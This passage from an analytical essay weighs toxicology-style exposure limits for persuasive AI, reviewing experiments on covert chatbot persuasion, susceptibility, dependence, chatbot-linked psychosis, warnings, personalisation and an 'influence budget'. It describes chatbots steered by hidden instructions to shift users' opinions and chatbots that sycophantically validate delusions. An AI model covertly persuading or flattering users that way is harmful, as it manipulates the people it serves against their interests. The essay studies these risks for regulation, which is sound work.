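### Why covert persuasion had so little effect

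Velez and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the instruction or the language models were too weak to persuade anyone, but their other experiments make this unlikely. In the social media pilot, a similar hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations when people were paid to discuss the subject. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, the two models behind the chatbot each argued about basic income in a single conversation. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

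The other explanation is that people seldom encountered the argument, and four in ten never did. This explains only part of the gap, because those who did encounter it still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument.

The accumulation model supports them. The covert group had an average of about 1.2 persuasive conversations each. If these were spread evenly over the eight weeks and faded with a 22-day half-life, about 47% of their combined effect would have remained at the end. Had each one been as strong as the open conversation, the final effect would have been

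1.2 × 0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 0.20 standard deviations.

The measured effect was a sixth of that, so rarity and fading alone cannot explain the result. Either each covert conversation had a much weaker effect than an open one, or the effect of covert remarks fades much faster.

Velez and colleagues also list reasons why the effect of covert persuasion could be smaller or larger outside their study. It might be even smaller in ordinary life, because they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to use the chatbot, and added features that created more openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election. But a determined company could do more than they did by using a less restrained instruction, training the model itself to be persuasive, or drawing on biased sources. The study may also have understated the effect because participants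 had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began and knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the final one to measure how long each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The experiment therefore shows how much influence had built up after eight weeks, but not how quickly it faded once the persuasion stopped.

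### A small effect does not establish a safe dose

The results don't justify treating the covert dose as a no-effect level and setting a limit just above it. The best estimate of the dose's effect is not zero, and even a result of exactly zero would have provided little evidence about larger doses.

The result even fits a model with no threshold at all. Judging by the median word counts, a covert conversation contained about a quarter as much argument about basic income as the open one. If opinion change were proportional to the number of words, it would also have about a quarter of the effect, or 0.09 standard deviations. After allowing for the number of conversations and for fading, the expected result is

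1.2 × 0.47 × 0.09 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

This is close to the measured 0.034 and well within its margin of error. The calculation is rough because it uses medians and assumes that only those words matter. But it shows that a linear no-threshold model, in which no dose is safe, could explain the small effect.

The experiment also doesn't show that people tolerate covert persuasion well. Much of their protection came from the chatbot having few openings to persuade them. Someone who asks a chatbot about jobs and money every day would create many more, and a company could tell it to raise the subject unprompted. Velez and colleagues argue that such a company would be easier to catch and would put off its users. To test the second point, they generated more openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages. A program that predicts which replies users will prefer scored the covert replies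 0.41 standard deviations higher. The risk of losing users may deter a company from raising the dose, but it would not help a regulator find the dose at which harm begins.

Small average effects can still matter when they reach many people. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users would change the position of 100,000 of them. Velez and colleagues say that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. The interval around the 1-point estimate includes both no change and a shift more than three times as large.

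### Conversations repeated week after week

The covert experiment gave people few persuasive conversations over a long period, while *Talk2AI* gave them a long conversation on the same subject every week. Each of its 770 Italian participants was assigned one of four language models and one topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. They discussed that topic for ten turns a week over four weeks. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

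In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that conviction changed little. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less so, and ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next. Participants' reports of having changed their minds varied more. The two measures could conflict, as in a sample record from the dataset where one participant gave a conviction score of 100 and an opinion-change score of 50 after the same conversation.

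Carrillo and colleagues interpret the opinion-change score as a feeling of having been influenced, which doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change of belief. A regulator who added up those weekly scores could therefore record a growing dose in someone whose beliefs had not changed. People can also adopt better arguments for a view they already hold, in which case both scores could be accurate.

*Talk2AI* provides only limited evidence about accumulated persuasion, because the models were not told to argue for a fixed position. They were told in a hidden first-turn instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, and in later turns to keep replies to about 100 words and stay on the subject. The website also encouraged participants to challenge the AI. The experiment had no group without AI conversations and no later follow-up, and it first measured conviction after the first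 conversation, so it could have missed an immediate shift. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

Repeated exposure might also change how people respond to the next conversation, which the simple accumulation model leaves out. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed misinformation with an AI over a month. Their agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the researchers' measure of independent thinking did not improve. If people grow more willing to agree, later doses could have larger effects than earlier ones, and the multiples calculated above would no longer be upper bounds. But the AI helped these participants recognise false claims, so they may have agreed more because they found it reliable.

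Other responses can build up even as the conversations become less appealing. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, sadness about losing the chatbot followed this pattern.

To measure accumulation properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different numbers of persuasive conversations and survey them for months afterwards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recommends testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Without such an experiment, a regulator could cite the three-week half-life to justify a monthly limit, or the ten-month follow-up to justify a limit covering a much longer period, and the evidence would not settle which was right.

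## Differences in susceptibility between people

Most of the effects described so far are averages, and a limit that protected only the average person would leave many others unprotected. Toxicologists protect more sensitive people with the uncertainty factor of 10, which many treat as the product of two factors of about 3.2, one for differences in how much of a substance reaches the vulnerable organ and one for differences in how strongly the organ reacts.

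Regulators can set a separate limit for a sensitive group if they can identify it in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows an adult radiation worker 50 millisieverts a year (the sievert measures radiation dose, weighted by the harm it does). Workers under 18 may receive a tenth of that. A worker who has declared a pregnancy may receive 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy, and a member of the public may receive 1 millisievert a year from a licensed operation.

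Some people's sensitivity shows only after exposure, so employers also look for early damage. OSHA's benzene rule requires blood tests. If an abnormal result leads the doctor to refer a worker to a specialist, the employer must keep that worker away from areas where exposure could exceed the action level.

Regulators could copy any of these measures for persuasive AI output, but only if people differ enough in susceptibility to need them and those differences are predictable enough to act on.

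### Susceptibility to argument

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested whether the small average effects of political messages conceal large effects on particular people, as political scientists had long suspected. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments in which 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved ratings by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

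An uncertainty factor, however, depends on the ratio between groups, which the experiments measured poorly. The advertisements moved Democrats 0.035 points more than Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035, so the 95% interval for the difference extends to about 0.10 points. That is trivial on a five-point scale but nearly twice the average effect. One of the paper's four tests for uniform effects rejected uniformity (p = 0.0002), and *Errata*, a later list of eight corrections, does not change that count. Coppock and colleagues tested only one personal trait, party.

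The table lists a few more comparisons from chatbot experiments. The first row comes from the *Levers* experiments and the others from the eight-week experiment on basic income.

| Groups compared | Average effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People who initially disagreed, and all participants | 15.2 and 9.4 points | 1.6 |
| Open persuasion: supporters of basic income, and opponents | 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations | 1.9 |
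| Covert persuasion: opponents of basic income, and supporters | 0.057 and 0.022 standard deviations | 2.6 |
| Covert persuasion: people who trusted the chatbot, and people who did not | 0.060 and 0.021 standard deviations | 2.9 |

Supporters of basic income shifted their views more than opponents in open conversation, but opponents shifted more under covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues link this to how often the chatbot raised the subject, because arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversation than arguments against it. People assigned the favourable arguments had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for those assigned the opposing arguments. As with a chemical, a person's apparent sensitivity depends on both their exposure and their response to it.

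None of the ratios is close to 10, and the covert ones are very imprecise. The difference between people who trusted the chatbot and those who did not could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

A factor of 2 or 3 may not be enough. A toxicologist's factor divides the dose, and a twofold difference in effect corresponds to a twofold difference in dose only if the dose-response curve is a straight line. On the saturating curve in the earlier example, 8 units of exposure had an effect of 20. Someone twice as susceptible would reach the same effect at about 1.1 units, so protecting them would require a factor of about 7.

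Group averages also hide differences within each group. Each participant either has the persuasive conversation or does not, so a single-conversation experiment can't show how much that person's views would have changed in the other condition.

Repeated conversations make differences between individuals easier to see. In one statistical model of the *Talk2AI* data, Carrillo and colleagues found that the traits and conversation features they measured explained 17% of the variation in participants' weekly ratings of how much their opinion had changed. When they added a constant tendency for each participant, the model explained 55%. People therefore seem to differ consistently, but largely for reasons the questionnaires did not measure.

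A more flexible machine-learning model explained 34% of the variation, but its predictions were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in language models was the best predictor. Agreeable people, extraverts and people who enjoy demanding thought also reported more change.

These ratings are a weak measure of persuasion. Some of the consistency may reflect how people use a slider, since some people choose high numbers for almost anything. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that language models persuade only psychologically susceptible people, but their study cannot establish that because it relied on self-reported change and had no comparison group. Its predictions are also too inaccurate for a regulator to use in setting personal limits.

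### Susceptibility to dependence

The people most easily persuaded may not be the ones most likely to become dependent. In a four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked heavier use to worse outcomes but did not show that heavier use caused them. One of those outcomes was emotional dependence, and that link held after allowing for participants' earlier scores. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged 27.7.

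Average dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People's scores at that point strongly predicted their scores at the end of the study (β = 0.76), so an early questionnaire might help identify people at risk of dependence, much as blood tests help identify workers at risk from benzene.

Dependence was also higher among people who had used companion chatbots before and people who trusted the chatbot. A tendency to become attached to others predicted loneliness. All these comparisons were exploratory, and Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the trial, when dependence might already have increased it.

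Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence.

But heavy use is only a rough guide to who is at risk. Phang and colleagues also surveyed 1,743 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, and 2,333 randomly selected voice users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey could have missed badly affected users, because people chose whether to answer it. If its results are roughly right, a cap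 on heavy use would restrict many people who are not dependent.

In these studies, trust was linked to both opinion change and dependence, but the other predictors differed. Enjoyment of demanding thought was linked to reported opinion change, and experience of companion apps was linked to dependence. Kirk and colleagues have yet to publish their persuasion results, which could show how much overlap there is between people prone to opinion change and people prone to dependence.

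### Mental health crises

A much smaller number of people become suicidal or psychotic while using chatbots. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. Delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

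The reports suggest that a medical history would identify only some of these people in advance. About 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, while 45% suggested that a new mental illness had appeared. The 32% is probably too low, because the form for friends and relatives had no question about diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, the figure was 55%.

Voluntary reports can't show how common such crises are, or whether the chatbot caused them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose records described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

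Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. But most had some psychiatric history. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, and the researchers classified only three as previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had brought on new symptoms. The search could find only cases where a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down, so the true number may be much higher.

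OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, puts at about 560,000 people. The 0.07% is not comparable with the 0.013% from Vanderbilt. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs in a given week, whatever the cause, and many of them would presumably have been ill without a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues covered more than three years and counted patients whose clinicians had linked a chatbot to their illness.

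If severe harm affects perhaps one user in several thousand, dividing everyone's limit by 10 would be a poor remedy, because it would greatly restrict ordinary users and nobody knows whether a tenth of the usual dose would be safe for someone close to psychosis. The equivalent of medical surveillance looks more promising. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, seldom at a single tipping point. That could leave time to notice and intervene. Bergson and colleagues suggest that psychiatric staff routinely ask patients about their use of AI.

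A cap on persuasion might miss the exposure that matters in these cases. In many of the reports, the chatbot agreed with what the person already believed, so a tool designed to detect attempts to change someone's mind could record almost nothing while a delusion grew.

There is also little direct evidence for setting a separate limit for children, although some laws already treat them differently. Thirteen of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed concerned people under 18, but the main trials of AI persuasion enrolled adults.

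### Warnings and perceived bias

Reading a paragraph of text can change a person's susceptibility to AI persuasion, whereas people can do little about their sensitivity to benzene. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model that tried to change their view on a political issue.

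In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its effect by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 issues. The general warning reduced its effect by 3.23 points, although the interval just includes zero. A version that also revealed which side the AI would argue for reduced the effect about as much, by 3.50 points.

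Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimated that warnings cut opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). They calculated a percentage for each issue or strategy and then averaged the percentages. Pooling the results in points instead gives a reduction of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the pooled 8.4-point change in the unwarned groups. The warnings clearly helped, but the estimated size of the effect depends on the averaging method.

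The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. The experiments did not test whether people would also start to resist accurate corrections.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some evidence that people's susceptibility might depend on whether they think the AI is biased against their party. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct each participant's view in a three-round conversation.

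Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger message. The share of people who abandoned the view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the stronger one. People given the stronger message stayed engaged, writing and arguing more. The message therefore made people less susceptible, but in this case it also left more of them mistaken.

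The message's protective effect did not vary detectably with partisan strength or trust in AI. But the message slightly lowered general trust in AI, unlike the warnings that Orchinik and Rand used.

Longer training can also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people act as a language model during its training. The exercise reduced their odds of being persuaded and improved their scores on an AI-literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. A regulator therefore could not use such a questionnaire to decide who needed a stricter limit.

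Warnings resemble hearing protectors, which reduce the noise that reaches a worker's ear without making the factory quieter. Hygienists prefer to reduce the noise itself, partly because people wear protectors badly or take them off. Warnings may similarly fail if people stop reading them. Each of these experiments involved a single conversation, so they can't show whether a warning still works after someone has seen it many times.

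### Chatbots that adapt to their users

A chatbot can gather a great deal of information about its user, and could use it to choose the subjects, arguments and tone that affect that person most. Dose would then depend on susceptibility. Toxicologists can simplify their work by assuming the two are independent, because a solvent does not adapt to each worker's sensitivity.

If each person's effect is their dose multiplied by their susceptibility, the average effect across a population is

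average effect = average dose × average susceptibility + covariance of dose and susceptibility.

The covariance between susceptibility and dose is positive when more susceptible people receive larger doses, and zero when the two are unrelated. Suppose two people have susceptibilities of 1 and 3, and each receives 4 units of persuasion. Multiplying susceptibility by dose gives effects of 4 and 12, with an average of 8. If the chatbot gave the first person 2 units and the second 6, the average dose would still be 4, but the effects would be 2 and 18, with an average of 10. The effect on the more susceptible person would be 50% larger, but a regulator who monitored only average exposure would see no change.

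Some of this could happen even if the chatbot learns nothing, since people who trust it may both use it more and believe it more readily. Tailored arguments would add to the problem by making each unit of exposure more persuasive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that the evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive is mixed. In 2024 experiments, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, including on how much they would pay or donate. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was given basic demographic information about its opponent and had 81.7% higher odds of changing their opinion than a human debater did. But that figure compares a personalised AI with a person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information.

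The *Levers* experiments compared personalised and generic AI more directly, using instructions and additional training to tailor arguments to people's demographic details or initial views. Personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model or its style of argument. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, memory also made little difference to most outcomes, though it made people see the chatbot more as a friend and believe more readily that AI is conscious.

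Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of personalisation over time in *Tailored to you*. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for daily 15-to-20-minute conversations about relationships, and analysed the 992 who completed all five days. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. The third had no personal information.

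Participants noticed the personalisation, but their feelings of closeness to the chatbot grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. To test over-reliance, the researchers had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and led participants to believe that a bonus depended partly on choosing plausible ones. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

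After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people without personalisation, perhaps because the chatbot's familiarity felt intrusive. The gap narrowed during the week, especially for people whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile. The memory chatbot had nothing in memory on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may explain some of the initial resistance.

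Memory did have two effects that could matter over a longer period. People's disclosures of personal information increased faster with the memory chatbot than with the generic one (p = 0.011), which would give the memory chatbot more information to adapt to. People also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the household-object task (p = 0.027). Both results come from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple tests, so either could be due to chance.

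These trials are good evidence that giving a chatbot personal information does not automatically make it much more influential. They are weaker evidence about a system that learns from each person's reactions and aims to influence that person. The chatbots that Akbulut and colleagues tested gave advice over only five days and had no hidden aim. The *Levers* chatbots were trying to persuade, but each had only one conversation in which to do it. Companies also have a commercial reason to adapt chatbots to users more closely than most of these experiments did. In a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, users preferred models trained on their own preferences to models that were only given information about them.

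Measuring average effects could also miss severe harm to a few people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, describes a proposed "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot matches a person's language, personalises its replies and agrees too readily, and so helps build a delusion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, similarly propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. In both accounts, the chatbot adapts to a person's vulnerabilities without anyone intending it.

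The case reports behind these proposals can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis, but the null results on personalisation are weak evidence against a causal link. A trial of 1,000 people with no crises would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, which is four times the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI sees possible signs of psychosis or mania.

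## Deriving a numerical limit

To set a numerical limit despite these uncertainties, a regulator would first have to decide what to limit. AI research's closest equivalent to an exposure limit is a proposal to cap how much an AI system may change what a person wants.

### An influence budget

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat a person's preferences as something that an AI system changes while it tries to satisfy them. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. They propose several constraints on how a system may change these preferences, including one they call bounded influence, which sets an influence budget.

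In their notation, π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and θₜ is the person's preferences at time t. A baseline policy, π₀, provides the comparison. It describes how the person's preferences would have developed without the influence in question. The divergence at time t is the distance d between the preferences expected under the two policies:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

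The system is acceptable only if it meets both of these conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is the influence budget for the whole period, and δ_max caps the divergence at any single step.

The budget works much like a time-weighted average, because dividing B by the number of steps gives the largest average divergence allowed. Suppose each step is a day, the period is 30 days, and the regulator allows an average shift of 1 point on a 100-point opinion scale, so B is 30. A conversation on the first day that moves someone 10 points, with an effect that fades with a 22-day half-life, uses 197, more than six times the budget. The same conversation on the last day uses only 10. A company could therefore save its persuasion for the end of the period, which might be the day before an election.

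The cap on single steps closes that gap, as a short-term limit does for solvents. If δ_max is 3 points, the 10-point conversation exceeds the cap on any day. The budget is still needed because a shift of 3 points a day would satisfy the cap but add up to 90 points over the month.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at a given moment. Someone whose opinion drifted by only 1 point a day would still exceed a 3-point cap on the fourth day. The cap is therefore closer to an occupational ceiling. To limit speed, a regulator would have to cap the change since the previous step, Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1).

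The budget also differs from an occupational limit because it restricts the response instead of the dose. The regulator therefore does not have to choose whether to measure dose in minutes, words or claims. But someone then has to estimate people's preferences, which a system can only infer from what they do and say. Asking people directly can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information.

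The formula compares expected preferences, so opposite shifts can cancel out if the regulator estimates them from group averages. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, the covert chatbot argued against each person's view. Opponents moved towards supporting the policy by 0.057 standard deviations, and supporters moved away from it by 0.022. There were more supporters than opponents, so average support across the two groups changed by less than 0.01. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 because they counted movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. A regulator would have to do the same, or a chatbot that pushed people in different directions could appear to have no influence.

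### The choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a person's support for a policy rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale during a month of using a new chatbot. The middle column gives invented figures for what that person's support would have been at the end of the month under each baseline.

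| Baseline | Support after a month | Influence of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person's opinion at the start | 50 | 10 points |
| No chatbot | 54 | 6 points |
| A chatbot already on the market | 57 | 3 points |
| A human adviser | 62 | 2 points |

With a limit of 5 points, the new chatbot would fail against the first two baselines and pass against the others.

The person's opinion at the start of the month is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it attributes every later change to the chatbot, including changes caused by the news. A no-chatbot baseline is like the clean air given to a control group in toxicology. It suits a rule against manipulation, but it also treats whatever the person would have believed without the chatbot as the right outcome. A chatbot that talked someone out of a conspiracy theory would therefore use up more of its budget than one that left the belief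 alone. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

Kanwal and Tran also describe what happens when a rule is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues had earlier proposed approving a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences in the model. Inaction always passes that test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to select inaction in many real situations.

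Comparing each new chatbot with those already on the market would let their influence increase with each generation. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such comparisons can make increasingly dangerous models seem acceptable. If each new model is allowed to exceed its predecessor's effect by 3 points, five generations could add 15 points.

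A limit based on human persuasiveness depends on which people the AI is compared with. In the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, the AI moved opinion by 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did, 7.0 points more than professional canvassers did, and 5.6 points more than competitive debaters did. A regulator who let AI be as persuasive as a skilled person would therefore allow much more influence than one who let it be only as persuasive as a neutral chat.

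Nobody can observe the baseline for a single user. Experimenters estimate it from a control group, but they have to decide what that group does. Velez and colleagues used an unmodified chatbot as the control in their main experiment and a balanced account in their social media pilot, and the balanced account may itself have changed some people's minds.

### A limit measured in words

Kanwal and Tran give no values for B or δ_max. The basic income experiment provides enough data to attempt a rough estimate, but only as an illustration. Suppose a regulator wants support for a basic income of $1,500 a month to shift by no more than 1 percentage point, and measures the dose in words.

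One openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The AI's sentences that named basic income contained a median of 212 words. If the effect is proportional to the number of words,

limit = 212 / 21 ≈ 10 words.

The covert chatbot's instructions defined basic income as "a policy of unconditional, regular cash payments to every person". That definition is ten words long, so a chatbot would reach the limit just by giving it. If the regulator then divided the limit by 10 to protect sensitive people, the chatbot could use only one word, too few for the name "basic income".

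The covert condition gives a very different limit. Participants had an average of about 2.2 conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, with a median of 54 words each. That makes roughly 121 words over eight weeks for a shift of about 1 point, so the limit is now 121 words, or 12 after dividing by 10.

The covert figure is much less certain. The 95% interval for the open conversation runs from 17 to 25 points, which would put the limit between 9 and 13 words. The interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. An effect of 3.7 points would put the limit at about 33 words, while a true effect of zero or less would imply no limit.

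A toxicologist might prefer to start from a no-effect level, but whether the covert dose qualifies depends on which outcome is measured. Its effect on support for $1,500 a month, coded as yes or no, was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.224). Its effect on the average of three questions about basic income was significant (p = 0.025), so the same dose in the same people would count as a no-effect level on the first measure and a harmful dose on the second.

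To produce the yes-or-no measure, Velez and colleagues treated the question as a hypothetical ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against, a rule they had not specified in advance. On the original five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12% of the scale's range. A regulator who allowed a shift of 1% of that range would set the limit at 17 words instead of 10.

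Much of the gap between 10 and 121 words comes from how the regulator counts. The table starts with the open conversation, then applies three successive corrections to the covert figure.

| Basis for the limit | Words for a 1-point shift | After dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 10 | 1 |
| Covert persuasion, counting every mention of basic income | 121 | 12 |
| Counting only conversations that argued the assigned side | 65 | 7 |
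| Also allowing for fading, with a 22-day half-life | 31 | 3 |
| Also using the three-question measure of the effect | 15 | 1.5 |

The first correction matters because the covert chatbot often mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side. It clearly argued that side in only about 1.2 conversations per participant. The second allows for the weeks between those conversations and the final survey, assuming the conversations were spread evenly over the experiment. The third uses the more precise measure of opinion, on which the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one. Applying that ratio to the 21-point shift gives a covert effect of about 2 points instead of 1.

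After these corrections, the two limits are close, given the margins of error, so the experiment does not show that a word persuades less in a passing remark than in an open argument. But the corrections depend on context that a word count leaves out, such as whether the words were part of an argument for one side and how long ago the person read them. The count also covers only sentences that named basic income. If other sentences in the open conversation did some of the persuading, the limit of ten words is too strict.

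In both conditions, the AI argued against people's views without being asked. A student who asked for the best case for basic income, or someone who wanted to test their own opinion, would reach the limit just as quickly. Requested and concealed arguments of the same length might move opinion equally, but few people would want the same limit for both.

### Who chooses the default assumptions

The ten-word limit also assumes a straight dose-response line from zero to 212 words. The experiment did not test open conversations of different lengths, so other curves also fit its result. If the earlier hypothetical curves are stretched to pass through 21 points at 212 words, the threshold curve gives a limit of 111 words and the saturating curve gives fewer than two. A regulator could therefore change the limit by a factor of about 60 by choosing a different curve, without disputing any measurement.

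In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Bogen (2026) argues that choices like this are political even when they look technical. The essay compares AI with PFAS, industrial chemicals that spread into water supplies and people's blood before public research established their harms. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up similarly, from small exposures whose victims are hard to identify.

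One of Bogen's examples is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law that forbade approving any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. When regulators used it to ban artificial sweeteners after studies on rats, critics objected that people would never consume such large doses. Public health advocates replied that better measurement was revealing harms that had always existed. During the same period, federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different methods to extrapolate to low doses. The Red Book was partly a response to the loss of trust that followed.

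The Delaney Clause banned any food additive found to cause cancer, whatever the dose. An equivalent rule for persuasion would allow no persuasive output. Kanwal and Tran come close to this with a separate constraint on factual beliefs, under which a system may not increase at all the expected error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. A limit of zero is more plausible there than for opinion change in general, because people have no need for false information.

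Bogen's main example is radiation. American radiation protection has relied on the linear no-threshold model since the 1950s, and in 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model and adopt new limits within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", noting that the order cited no supporting evidence.

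So far, the order has changed the rules around the limits more than the limits themselves. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to keep its existing dose limits for workers and the public. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the draft also keeps the linear no-threshold model. But the draft would abolish the duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that this duty requires operators to keep reducing doses even when they are below the legal maximum. The duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, because if every dose adds some risk, reducing doses below the limit still prevents harm.

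McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that a "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with stricter precautions as doses near the limit. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change only removes ambiguity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the commission confirmed the science but weakened the protection based on it. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA from its rules. AIP reported that the commission's final rules were due in November 2026.

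Under the proposal, a radiation worker's limit would still be 50 millisieverts a year, but their actual dose could rise. A regulator of persuasion would also have to decide whether companies must keep reducing exposure below the limit or only stay within it. A duty to minimise persuasion might suit hidden advertising but would make little sense for a debate that the user had asked for.

Bogen also worries about who holds the evidence, because AI companies know their systems best and may keep their findings private for years, as DuPont did with its early findings on PFAS. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the developer's choice of test determined that conclusion. Like the Red Book committee, Bogen therefore wants to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable.

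Better estimates would not settle that decision. Bogen cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought risk assessment moved political fights into a framework that only looked technical, and that the search for precision could become a permanent excuse for delay. The essay also cites Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication. He argued that experts focus on how much harm a risk does and ignore outrage, while the public does the reverse, and that policy should consider both. For example, covert persuasion moved opinion much less than open argument did, but many people would probably want a stricter limit on it because the chatbot hid its purpose.

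### Thresholds for models

AI companies and researchers have mostly proposed thresholds for models rather than limits on people's exposure. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before it counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold limits how much the model may increase the likelihood of a particular harm, such as criminals using it to cause a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to put into practice.

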